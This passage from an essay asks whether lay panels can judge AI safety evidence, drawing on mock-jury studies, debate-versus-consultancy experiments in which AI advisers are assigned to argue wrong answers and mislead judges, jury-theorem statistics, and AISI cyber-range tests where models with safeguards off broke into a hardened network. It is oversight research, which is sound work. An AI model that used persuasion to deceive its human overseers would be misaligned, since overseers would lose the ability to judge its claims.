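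American judges are supposed to consider, among other things, whether an expert's theory is *falsifiable*, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong, and how often the expert's method gives a wrong answer (its error rate). Gatowski and colleagues asked state judges across the country how they would apply these standards. Only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4% had a sufficient grasp of error rates. Few asked the interviewer to explain. In a separate survey of three states, nearly 80% of judges said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

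These results make judges' frequent agreement with juries less reassuring, and they are a reason against having an ordinary judge decide technical cases alone. Hans cites a finding that only about 7% of federal judges had a degree in science or technology.

Lawyers did no better. When Kovera and colleagues showed them the same materials, 95% planned to ask the judge to exclude the study, whichever version they had read. This alone proves little, because lawyers have good reason to object to anything that hurts their client. But they also challenged the sound study's design as often as the flawed ones'. So open argument may not expose a weak study if the lawyers have no expert to help them. These findings don't show whether jurors would follow a critic who did find the weakness.

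Trained researchers might do better. Wiechert and colleagues repeated their experiments with 180 people who had doctorates, which is the closest available test of Kantrowitz's idea that scientists from other fields could judge a dispute. These participants' confidence rose by 27 and 23 points when the sample was large, compared with 16 and 10 points for lay people. Unlike lay people, they also trusted replications (62) and meta-analyses (64) more than single new studies (57). Preregistration had no clear effect on them, and none of these features had a clear effect on how guilty they thought the suspect was.

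That advantage is real but not large, and it doesn't show that scientists notice confounds outside their own field, because Wiechert and colleagues did not test whether participants noticed confounds. Some of the participants may also have been psychologists judging their own subject. The kind of training people have probably matters more than their title. Kovera mentions research in which advanced psychology students were far better than advanced law students at assessing statistical claims and research methods. The law students' reasoning in these areas had not improved during their degree.

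The alternative to a lay panel on AI safety may often be a government agency or a committee whose members design evaluations for a living, rather than a judge or a scientist from a distant field. These people would presumably recognise more of these flaws than jurors do, but none of these experiments tested them. Their interests and opinions could still affect which reports they examined closely.

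### Which flaws people catch unaided

| Flaw | Lay people | People with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Very small sample | Noticed | Doctorate holders noticed, and reacted more strongly |
| Missing control group | Noticed in two experiments, but only in special circumstances in two others | Judges and lawyers did not notice |
| Result from a single study | Not noticed | Doctorate holders noticed |
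| Confound | Not noticed | Judges did not notice |
| Experimenter bias | Not noticed | Judges did not notice |
| Unsuitable or unreliable measure | Not noticed | Judges did not notice an unreliable test |

Lay people are best at noticing flaws when a study is plainly missing something or a number is too small, but they do badly when they have to work out how a seemingly harmless detail, such as who asked the questions, could have produced the result. Most of the evidence concerns psychological studies in American legal cases, and much of it comes from a few research groups, so lay people may notice different flaws in research on other subjects.

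A developer could easily satisfy a panel that judged reports this way. Running 10,000 automated tests instead of 100 costs relatively little, as does adding an older model for comparison. The report would then have a large sample and a control group, but the panel might not ask whether the older model had faced harder questions.

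## Whether hearing both sides leads non-experts to the right answer

A critic who knew the subject could tell the panel that the older model had faced harder questions. American courts rely on this kind of criticism. When the Supreme Court told federal judges in 1993 to screen scientific testimony, it reasoned that cross-examination and opposing evidence would limit the harm from bad science that still reached a jury. Psychologists have tested both safeguards by planting a flaw in an expert's study and having someone point it out to the jurors.

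### Opposing experts and cross-examination

In an experiment Levett and Kovera published in 2008, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert described a study that was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no other expert testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who criticised the study's method in one version but not in another.

Jurors became more sceptical of all the expert testimony, whereas the Supreme Court expected criticism to damage flawed studies and leave sound ones mostly unharmed. The jurors convicted more often whenever a prosecution expert testified, whether or not that expert discussed the method and whether or not the defence's study was sound.

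General scepticism does not make a panel better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence. Suppose a panel accepts 80% of sound safety reports and 75% of flawed ones, and a critic's appearance lowers both figures by 30 points. The panel now accepts fewer flawed reports, but the gap between the two rates is still 5 points, and it rejects half of the sound reports. This scepticism most hurts the side that has to prove its case. If a developer must show that its model is safe, a critic might win just by appearing. If the critic must show that the model is dangerous, the developer could defeat a sound warning by hiring someone to dispute it.

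The result does not seem to depend on one case. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005), a dissertation completed before the 2008 paper, reports three further studies, whose cases included a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. Ordinary opposing experts again made jurors doubt the experts on both sides. Levett also tried several ways to improve the testimony, but concluded only that they might help.

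According to Kovera's overview for the Association for Psychological Science, the disagreement led the jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the research, and so to doubt what both experts told them. Their reaction was defensible, and Anderson gives laypeople similar advice, which is to suspend judgment until experts agree. In one later experiment, jurors did become better at telling sound research from flawed when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to go through each flaw and explain how it undermined the conclusion.

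Cross-examination also has a mixed record. Questions based on the science helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group, but not that its measure was unsuitable or unreliable. This may be because a lawyer can expose a missing control group by asking whom the researchers compared their subjects with, whereas showing that a test measures the wrong thing requires explaining what it should measure and why it doesn't.

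### Debates about a hidden story

Mock trials usually have no known correct verdict, so these experiments show only how jurors respond to a flaw. Researchers who study debate as a way to supervise AI systems use questions with known answers and count how often the judge answers correctly. In theory, the honest debater has the advantage because a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Most of these studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually have the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

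Many of the questions come from QuALITY, a collection of reading comprehension questions about long texts, including science fiction stories. The hardest are those that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but that people with unlimited time got right. One is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped its passengers. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A writer arguing for the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and called this typical of bounty hunters. The writer arguing for the right answer quoted the same remark and pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

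The first attempts to help judges in this way failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one written argument for each answer, with no replies. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added rebuttals by professional writers. The researchers picked sixteen judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them look at the story itself. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could easily be chance. The arguments also made them confidently wrong somewhat more often, although this stopped when the researchers gave them a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

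In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge depended much more on the debaters. The judge never saw the story, except for short passages that the debaters, who could read all of it, chose to reveal. The software highlighted these passages to show the judge that they were exact quotations. Researchers call it *information asymmetry* when advocates can see material that the judge cannot. The judge could question both debaters, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

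Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A perfect judge would probably have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4 for consultancies.

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent would have had an incentive to reveal it. Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In a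 quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side had answered the other.

These judges probably did better than twelve people from a jury list would. Most had experience of competitive debate, and they all learned the right answer after each case, so they could improve with practice. Their skill still varied considerably, and the better half were right in at least 90% of debates. The comparison between debate and consultancy is also not quite like for like, because Michael and colleagues added consultancy several months into the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

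When GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, replaced the human advocates, debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, often repeated quotations and rarely addressed their opponent's points. The AI consultants were also bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when the consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

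In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved AI debaters' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They hired 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well. These judges were right 88% of the time after a three-round debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier research, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on a slightly harder mix of questions, so debate brought these judges close to the accuracy of people who knew the text.

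Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were, using AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Being more persuasive helped debaters on both sides, but it helped the one with the right answer more. If people respond the same way, the persuasive AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested would be more dangerous to a panel when advising it alone than when debating an equally persuasive system.

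### Judges who already hold a view

Judges in the story experiments began with almost no opinion. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Members of a safety panel will have read about AI, used it and perhaps formed a view of the company. Two newer experiments come closer to that situation.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, then questioned either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant over three rounds. The AI systems could cite reference sources. The table shows the share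 of right answers before and after the questioning.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but among sceptics it was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The two groups also started with almost equal scores, so general views about Covid-19 had little to do with how well people judged these claims. Someone who is sure that masks work may still not know how two kinds of mask compare. This makes the experiment a weaker test of prejudice than the labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" suggest.

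The study does show that a single adviser, called a consultant, can often talk judges out of the right answer. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge kept the right answer in only 49% of them. Judges were not following blindly, since they were more likely to change their minds when the consultant was right. Consultants with the right answer corrected a mistaken judge in 75% of sessions.

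Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better, and a judge who answered "50%" every time would get 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard one adviser, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. After debate they scored 0.231, which is only slightly better than that baseline.

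*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten technologies that few people know well, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides from what it already knew, with no hidden text, in three rounds of up to 100 words per speech. Each person judged one debate. Among 92 people who judged alone, the share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

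People began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the technology in general and had written each wrong answer to fit that belief. For example, one question asked about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The right answer was that the government banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The wrong answer was that it paid for research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never worked is likely to choose the wrong answer.

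Judges were misled by a false general belief more reliably than they were helped by a true one. Only 9 of the 45 judges with the false belief (20%) began with the right answer. The other 47 scored 62%, but they would have needed about 79% to bring the overall average up to 50%. Knowing that supersonic aircraft exist makes the right answer more likely, but it doesn't tell anyone what American policy was.

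After the debate, 19 judges had switched from a wrong answer to the right one and only 4 had switched the other way, so the improvement is probably not due to chance. But only 53 of the 92 judges ended with the right answer, which is not reliably better than a coin toss with so few judges. Much of the 16-point gain came from undoing a handicap the researchers had built in. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 35 still had it at the end. Judges with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate, even though they had read a correct argument by a capable advocate.

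The comparison with consultancy is weaker still. The final scores differ by about 9 points, but groups of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in four even if the two methods worked equally well. The groups also started 10 points apart. The methods differ more clearly in their effect on confidence, which rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, even though accuracy did not improve, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

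A panel could protect itself somewhat by approving a model only when its members felt very sure. Carro and colleagues pooled these judges with others who read a debate and then discussed it in groups. Overall, 61% of the judges were right, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more. But only about a quarter of the judges were that confident. Michael and colleagues' practised judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

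### Why a trusted quotation matters

When there is no text to quote, judges can lack a way to check a factual claim, as happened in the debate about supersonic flight. One debater stated that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, had begun commercial service in 1976. The other denied that anyone had developed a reliable supersonic airliner and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had heard of Concorde could settle the matter, but other judges had only the debaters' conflicting claims, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

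In the story experiments, a debater who made a false claim about the plot risked having the opponent quote the sentence that disproved it. The judge did not have to trust either debater, because the software verified the quotation. The log in the malicious-code example serves the same purpose. A debater can also use the rule to support a claim that no quotation could prove, such as that a story never mentions bounty hunters. If the story did mention them, the opponent would quote the line.

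Some evidence suggests that quotations account for much of the improvement in judges' accuracy. In the studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges became more accurate when they saw passages that the writers had picked out, and the written arguments added nothing further. Those judges could also look at the story, so the debaters had less to tell them. Michael and colleagues think this is one reason their own debates helped when the earlier ones had not. But they also made several other changes, including letting the judge ask questions and requiring debaters to be ready to defend a claim for as many rounds as the judge wanted. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed.

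Judges need to hear from an opponent as well as see quotations. In the same study, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet their judges did worse. A dishonest consultant can show the judge many genuine passages and leave out the one that matters. A company could do the same with its test logs, and a panel that had seen fifty authentic logs might feel well informed without having seen the one that showed a problem.

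The hidden text also makes these experiments unusually favourable to debate. The judge starts with no knowledge and no prejudice, the text contains the answer, and both debaters can find it. Carro and colleagues removed those advantages and got much lower scores, although their questions and judges also differed in other ways.

### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy experiments make the adviser wrong half the time, which is a harsh assumption about most experts and probably about most AI companies. The value of a second advocate depends on it. If human consultants deceived judges in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer, and judges were right in 74% of all cases, then judges must have accepted about 88% of the right answers. Suppose those rates held for 1,000 safety claims of which 100 were false, and that debate was 84% accurate for true and false claims alike:

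| Procedure | False claims accepted (of 100) | True claims rejected (of 900) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always believe the company | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Question the company alone | 40 | 108 | 148 |
| Hear the company and a critic | 16 | 144 | 160 |

Debate leads to the most mistakes in total but the fewest false claims being accepted. It is the better choice if accepting a false safety claim is much worse than rejecting a true one.

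Real judges would also trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people, telling them that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The system's own answer was right for three of the four. Everyone could question the system for as long as they liked, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

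People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest. That difference was not reliable, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI system's answers. People who had read both arguments did better than the rest on the questions the system got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

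This result may also reflect general scepticism. People who read both arguments moved less towards the system's answers overall, with no reliable sign that they resisted its wrong answers more than its right ones. The mock jurors similarly became sceptical of every expert once two of them disagreed. Among people who read both arguments, confidence was also a slightly worse guide to whether they were right than it was among people who had read none. Like the judges in the first reading comprehension study, they saw one argument for each side and no replies.

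Some people did catch the system's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the system's original answer was wrong. In 40, the person got the system to contradict itself, combined its answers to several questions, or did both. In another 20, the system gave the right answer during the conversation. A panel without a critic could question a company's witness in the same way, but it would have to think of the questions itself.

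### When two sides beat one

| Task | Evidence supplied to the advocates | After one adviser | After two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, human advocates | Hidden text, verified quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Story, AI advocates | Hidden text, verified quotations | 80% | 78% |
| Story, AI arguments selected for persuasiveness | Hidden text, verified quotations | 78% | 88% |
| Covid-19 claims | Reference sources | 60% | 70% |
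| Little-known technologies | None | 49% | 58% |
| Law, medicine and grammar, with an adviser right 75% of the time | None | 69% | 73% |

Adding a second advocate raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in four of the six comparisons, whether or not the experiment used a hidden text. The exceptions were the experiment with weak AI debaters from 2023 that failed to use the evidence they had, and the one in which the adviser was usually right and neither side replied to the other. Final accuracy varied much more than the gain from a second advocate, ranging from 58% to 88%. It was highest where judges could rely on verified quotations, but the tasks differ too much for the quotations to explain the whole gap.

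Studies with AI judges suggest that the critic's ability and the judge's diligence both matter when nothing is hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

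Mock jurors could rarely check an opposing expert's objections. They read that the expert considered a study flawed and that its author disagreed, so it was reasonable to doubt both. The visual demonstration may have worked because it let jurors follow the objection themselves. Judges in the story experiments could also check a debater's argument themselves whenever the debater produced a decisive quotation.

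Hearing two sides is therefore most likely to work better than hearing one when a single adviser would often be wrong, the critic has the same material and the skill to find what the adviser left out, and the judge can confirm the decisive point independently. The exchange also has to last long enough for each side to answer the other. Even then, how the advocates argue can matter nearly as much as having a second advocate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that rhetoric unrelated to the evidence shifted 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it.

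A company would meet most of these conditions if it gave its critic the full test logs and let an independent body certify the extracts that each side shows the panel. If the critic has only the company's published report, the panel will still hear two sides, but the critic will have to guess what the report leaves out.

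## Whether a panel judges better than one person

Most people in the debate experiments judged alone, but the twelve panelists have to reach a verdict together. A vote might cancel out their individual mistakes if they tend to make different ones. Discussion could also help if a member who notices a flaw can convince the others.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. It concerns a group that must choose between two answers, one of them right, and it has two conditions:

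- **Independence.** Whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- **Better-than-even accuracy.** Each member has the same chance *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half.

If both conditions hold, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of members *n*,

P(majority is right) = the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

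where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. If eleven people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 people this rises to 98%. But if the eleven are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

A safety panel could easily fail the second condition without knowing it. Suppose each member would accept 80% of sound reports and 75% of flawed ones. If most reports are sound, each member is right most of the time overall, but only 25% of the time on flawed reports. A majority of eleven members, judging independently, would accept 99% of sound reports and 97% of flawed ones. Voting would make them less sensitive to quality, narrowing the gap between the two acceptance rates from 5 percentage points to about 2.

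### Errors that judges share

The panelists' judgments are also unlikely to be independent, because they all hear the same witnesses. If the company's expert doesn't mention that an older model was tested on harder questions, all twelve may miss it.

The correlation *r* between judges' errors measures this. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which applies the same statistics to teams of AI models, approximates a group of *n* correlated voters by a smaller number of independent ones:

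effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Eleven judges with *r* = 0.3 carry about as much information as 2.75 independent judges. If each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time, compared with 75% if they were independent. A hundred such judges are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and the majority's accuracy stays below about 65% no matter how many more are added.

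Judges don't have to defer much to an expert for their judgments to have a correlation of 0.3. This would happen if each judge had a 55% chance of adopting the same expert's view and otherwise decided independently, provided the expert was no more accurate than the judges (0.55² is about 0.3). *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates the influence of such an "opinion leader" into standard measures of correlation. Following a much more accurate expert would make each judge more accurate, which could outweigh the loss of independence, but the panel would then add little to the expert's opinion.

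Even judges who defer to nobody see the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that the accuracy of such a jury's majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows. Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict in 80% of cases, and each judge reads it correctly 70% of the time. One judge is then right 62% of the time and a majority of eleven about 75%, but no panel can exceed 80%, however large. A second, independent test of the AI system could raise that limit. *Jury theorems* calls the idea that huge groups are infallible incorrect in almost all real applications.

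### Votes after a debate

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on groups of people who judge AI debates. They didn't hold real votes. Instead, they took 216 people who had each judged a debate about a little-known technology and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then worked out how each group would have voted:

| Method of counting | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after it |
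|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Votes weighted by each person's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

These gains of about 19 points combine the effects of reading the debate and majority voting. Individually, the same people gained about 13 points. Across the three experiments behind these figures, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Condorcet's formula predicts that three independent people with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. So voting seems to have added about 4 points to one person's accuracy.

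Even that is uncertain, because with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The advantage of weighting votes by confidence amounts to two of the 72 groups. Carro and colleagues call their group results preliminary.

The groups' membership made a much larger difference. In half of the groups, most members began with a true belief about the technology in general, and 83% of these groups were right after the debate. In the other half, most began with a false belief, and 42% were right. Debate had raised that share from 19%, but a majority vote among them would still have been wrong more than half the time.

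Discussion after the debate made judges more confident but not more accurate. In one of the three experiments that supplied the 216 judges, 127 people read a debate, gave their answers, and then discussed it by text in small groups for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. The share of right answers went from 63.0% to 62.2%, as six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. A longer discussion in person might have helped more.

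### Whether one knowledgeable member corrects the rest

Discussion matters most when only a few members have noticed a flaw. Suppose 30% of people would notice a certain confound. In a panel of eleven who judge independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one member notices it, but only an 8% chance that a majority does. A panel that voted without discussion would usually miss the flaw, so catching it depends on whether the members who noticed it can convince the rest.

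Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, give some reason for optimism about panels. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate numbers such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but pushed the groups' answers further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled more of the error.

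A single group, however, was no more accurate than the average of five people who hadn't talked. The twelve panelists would be a single group if they all deliberated together. They also have to approve or refuse, so one member's overestimate can't offset another's underestimate as it can when people estimate the height of a tower.

Jury research is closer to a panel's task. For *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, Ellsworth (1989) showed 216 adults a video of a murder trial and recorded the first hour of discussion in eighteen juries of twelve. The juries were good at correcting factual mistakes, and none still held a false view of an important fact after the hour. Jurors also did better on a factual quiz than people who had watched the trial but not discussed it.

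The juries were much worse at correcting mistakes about the law. When a jury changed its position on a legal point, it moved from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time. The most forceful speaker usually won, whether right or wrong. Juries also took little care in choosing a foreman. Ten of the eighteen chose a man who said he had experience, but the foremen were hardly more likely than other jurors to have served on a jury before (39% against 36%). Ellsworth excluded another jury because one member, an amateur actor who had recently starred in *12 Angry Men*, dominated it with arguments from the play.

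The difference between facts and law probably comes from what jurors could check. All twelve had watched the same testimony, so several could confirm a correct memory of it. They had no written copy of the judge's instructions, so a juror who remembered the law correctly could not prove it.

Finding a flaw in a safety report involves both kinds of problem. Any panelist can look up whether the older model faced harder questions, but they have to work out for themselves why this makes the comparison misleading. Many people in the planted-flaw experiments knew what the researchers had done and still didn't see why it mattered. A panelist who does see it would have to explain it to the others, who might side with someone more forceful.

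That panelist would have a better chance if a critic had already explained the flaw. In the mock trials about PCBs, Salerno and colleagues had jurors rate both experts before and after discussion. Where a lawyer had pointed out the flaws in the weaker study, the expert with the sound study led by 0.1 points on the six-point scale before discussion and by 1.6 after. Where the lawyer had attacked only things such as credentials and fees, that expert trailed by 0.2 points before discussion and led by 0.4 after. Salerno and colleagues conclude that discussion improved verdicts only in the first case, although average verdict scores rose by about the same amount in both.

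The jurors who favoured the sound study were also more persuasive when they added remarks about matters such as the experts' credentials, even though these were similar on both sides. Being right about the science was apparently not always enough to win over the others. Juries that made more comments were, if anything, less likely to agree on the verdict the sound study supported, though the researchers hadn't planned to test this.

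A lone dissenter may find it easier to argue for caution than for approval. *A jury of one* reports that juries sometimes overturn their initial majority, and that in mock trials minorities who favour acquittal persuade others more easily than minorities who favour conviction. Criminal courts tell jurors to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe, a doubtful panelist might have a similar advantage in arguing for refusal.

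### Panels of AI judges

A panel could also consist of AI systems, but their errors are much more alike. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to judge answers several times and took a majority vote. Errors in repeated votes from the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. For one small model, a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Combining models from different families didn't make the errors independent.

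Carro and colleagues ran panels of AI judges, instructing each judge to hold a true or false general belief about the technology. Majority voting among three copies of one model did not reliably improve accuracy, and neither did increasing the panel from three to seven. Making the copies agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when seven judges came from a mix of models and were assigned different personalities. Copies of a model have far more in common than twelve people do, so these figures are a poor guide to human panels.

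### Size, membership and voting rules

A larger panel gains little from extra votes if its members tend to make the same errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between members' errors, going from six members to twenty-four raises the effective number of independent votes only from 2.4 to 3.0. A better reason to enlarge a panel is that it becomes more likely to include someone who can spot the flaw. If one person in ten could spot it, a panel of six has a 47% chance of including such a person, a panel of twelve 72% and a panel of twenty-four 92%. In a review, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, likewise expected large, varied groups to outperform individuals at finding facts in complex cases, partly because they are more likely to include a very able member.

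Variety helps most when panel members differ in the things that lead people into error. Twelve people of different ages and backgrounds may still all trust the same company or all distrust it. Members of specialised juries would be more accurate individually, but may overlook the same things because they share the same training. The results on number estimates suggest that organisers could also divide a panel into small groups that talk separately before everyone meets.

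Members should probably write down a verdict before they discuss anything, since this is the only time when their judgments are close to independent. If they do this openly, they may then discuss less of the evidence. Half of Ellsworth's juries began with a vote, and they brought up fewer facts than the juries that waited, though the juries chose when to vote and may have differed in other ways. The psychologist Reid Hastie and his colleagues proposed that people who have stated a position in public tend to defend it. A secret ballot should avoid most of this pressure. Each member could also write down the worst weakness they had found, and the chair could read these out without names, so that the panel hears what quiet members noticed.

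The number of votes needed for approval can matter more than the number of members. The table returns to the eleven people who would each accept 80% of sound reports and 75% of flawed ones, and assumes that they vote independently:

| Votes needed to approve | Sound reports accepted | Flawed reports accepted | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 9 of 11 | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
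| 11 of 11 | 8.6% | 4.2% | 4 points |

Requiring nine of the eleven votes to accept a report makes this panel much better at telling sound reports from unsound ones, but it then rejects over a third of the sound ones. If all eleven members must vote to accept, the panel rejects almost every report.

Unanimity works differently if members can discuss the case first, because the majority then has to answer a lone objector instead of outvoting them. Earlier research that Salerno and colleagues cite found that sharing relevant information changes a group's decision most when the group must be unanimous. But the rule also pressures the objector to give in, and Ellsworth's juries often gave in to whoever spoke most forcefully. A secret final ballot requiring nine of the eleven votes would let an objector hold out without blocking the decision alone. That threshold would give the panel a sensitivity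 of about 16 points if members' errors were independent, but about 8 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3.

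## How AI safety evidence differs from what juries have been tested on

Researchers have mostly tested lay judgment on other kinds of evidence, such as rat studies, interviews with children and questions about short stories. None of the mock jury and debate experiments gave people an AI evaluation, a red-team report or a safety case.

A comparison between two AI models can contain a confound, just as a psychology experiment can, and people who miss confounds in one will probably miss them in the other. But a safety panel also has to predict what a system will do under conditions that may differ from the test. The system may behave differently because it is being tested, and the company that wants approval owns most of the evidence.

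### Capability tests

On 1 December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that testers build for models to attack. AISI had given the network strong security and had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

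The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest of 12 runs, so a reader could easily mistake five hours for the typical time. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

The conditions of the test matter more. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones that AISI disclosed:

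| Condition | What it means for a panel |
|---|---|
| Testers had switched off the models' safeguards | The result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do |
| Automated protection was running, but nobody responded to alerts | Active defenders might have stopped some attacks |
| An error in the router's set-up gave the models access to protected services | The models could skip a step that the designers meant them to complete |
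| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Attacks on a typical company could be harder or easier |
| The models worked with a limited budget and no human guidance | Better tools, more money or a skilled partner could improve the results |

The panel may conclude that both models can break into this network repeatedly, cheaply and without help, but not that any customer could use them to do so or that a well-defended company would be equally vulnerable. It also shouldn't assume that the many caveats make the models less dangerous than they look, because the last condition suggests they are more dangerous.

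The importance of some caveats depends on which organisation a test result is applied to. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks that the American cybersecurity agency CISA carried out on two organisations. The attackers got into both. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, but the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The lack of defenders in AISI's test would therefore matter a lot to a prediction about the water facility and perhaps very little to one about the government organisation.

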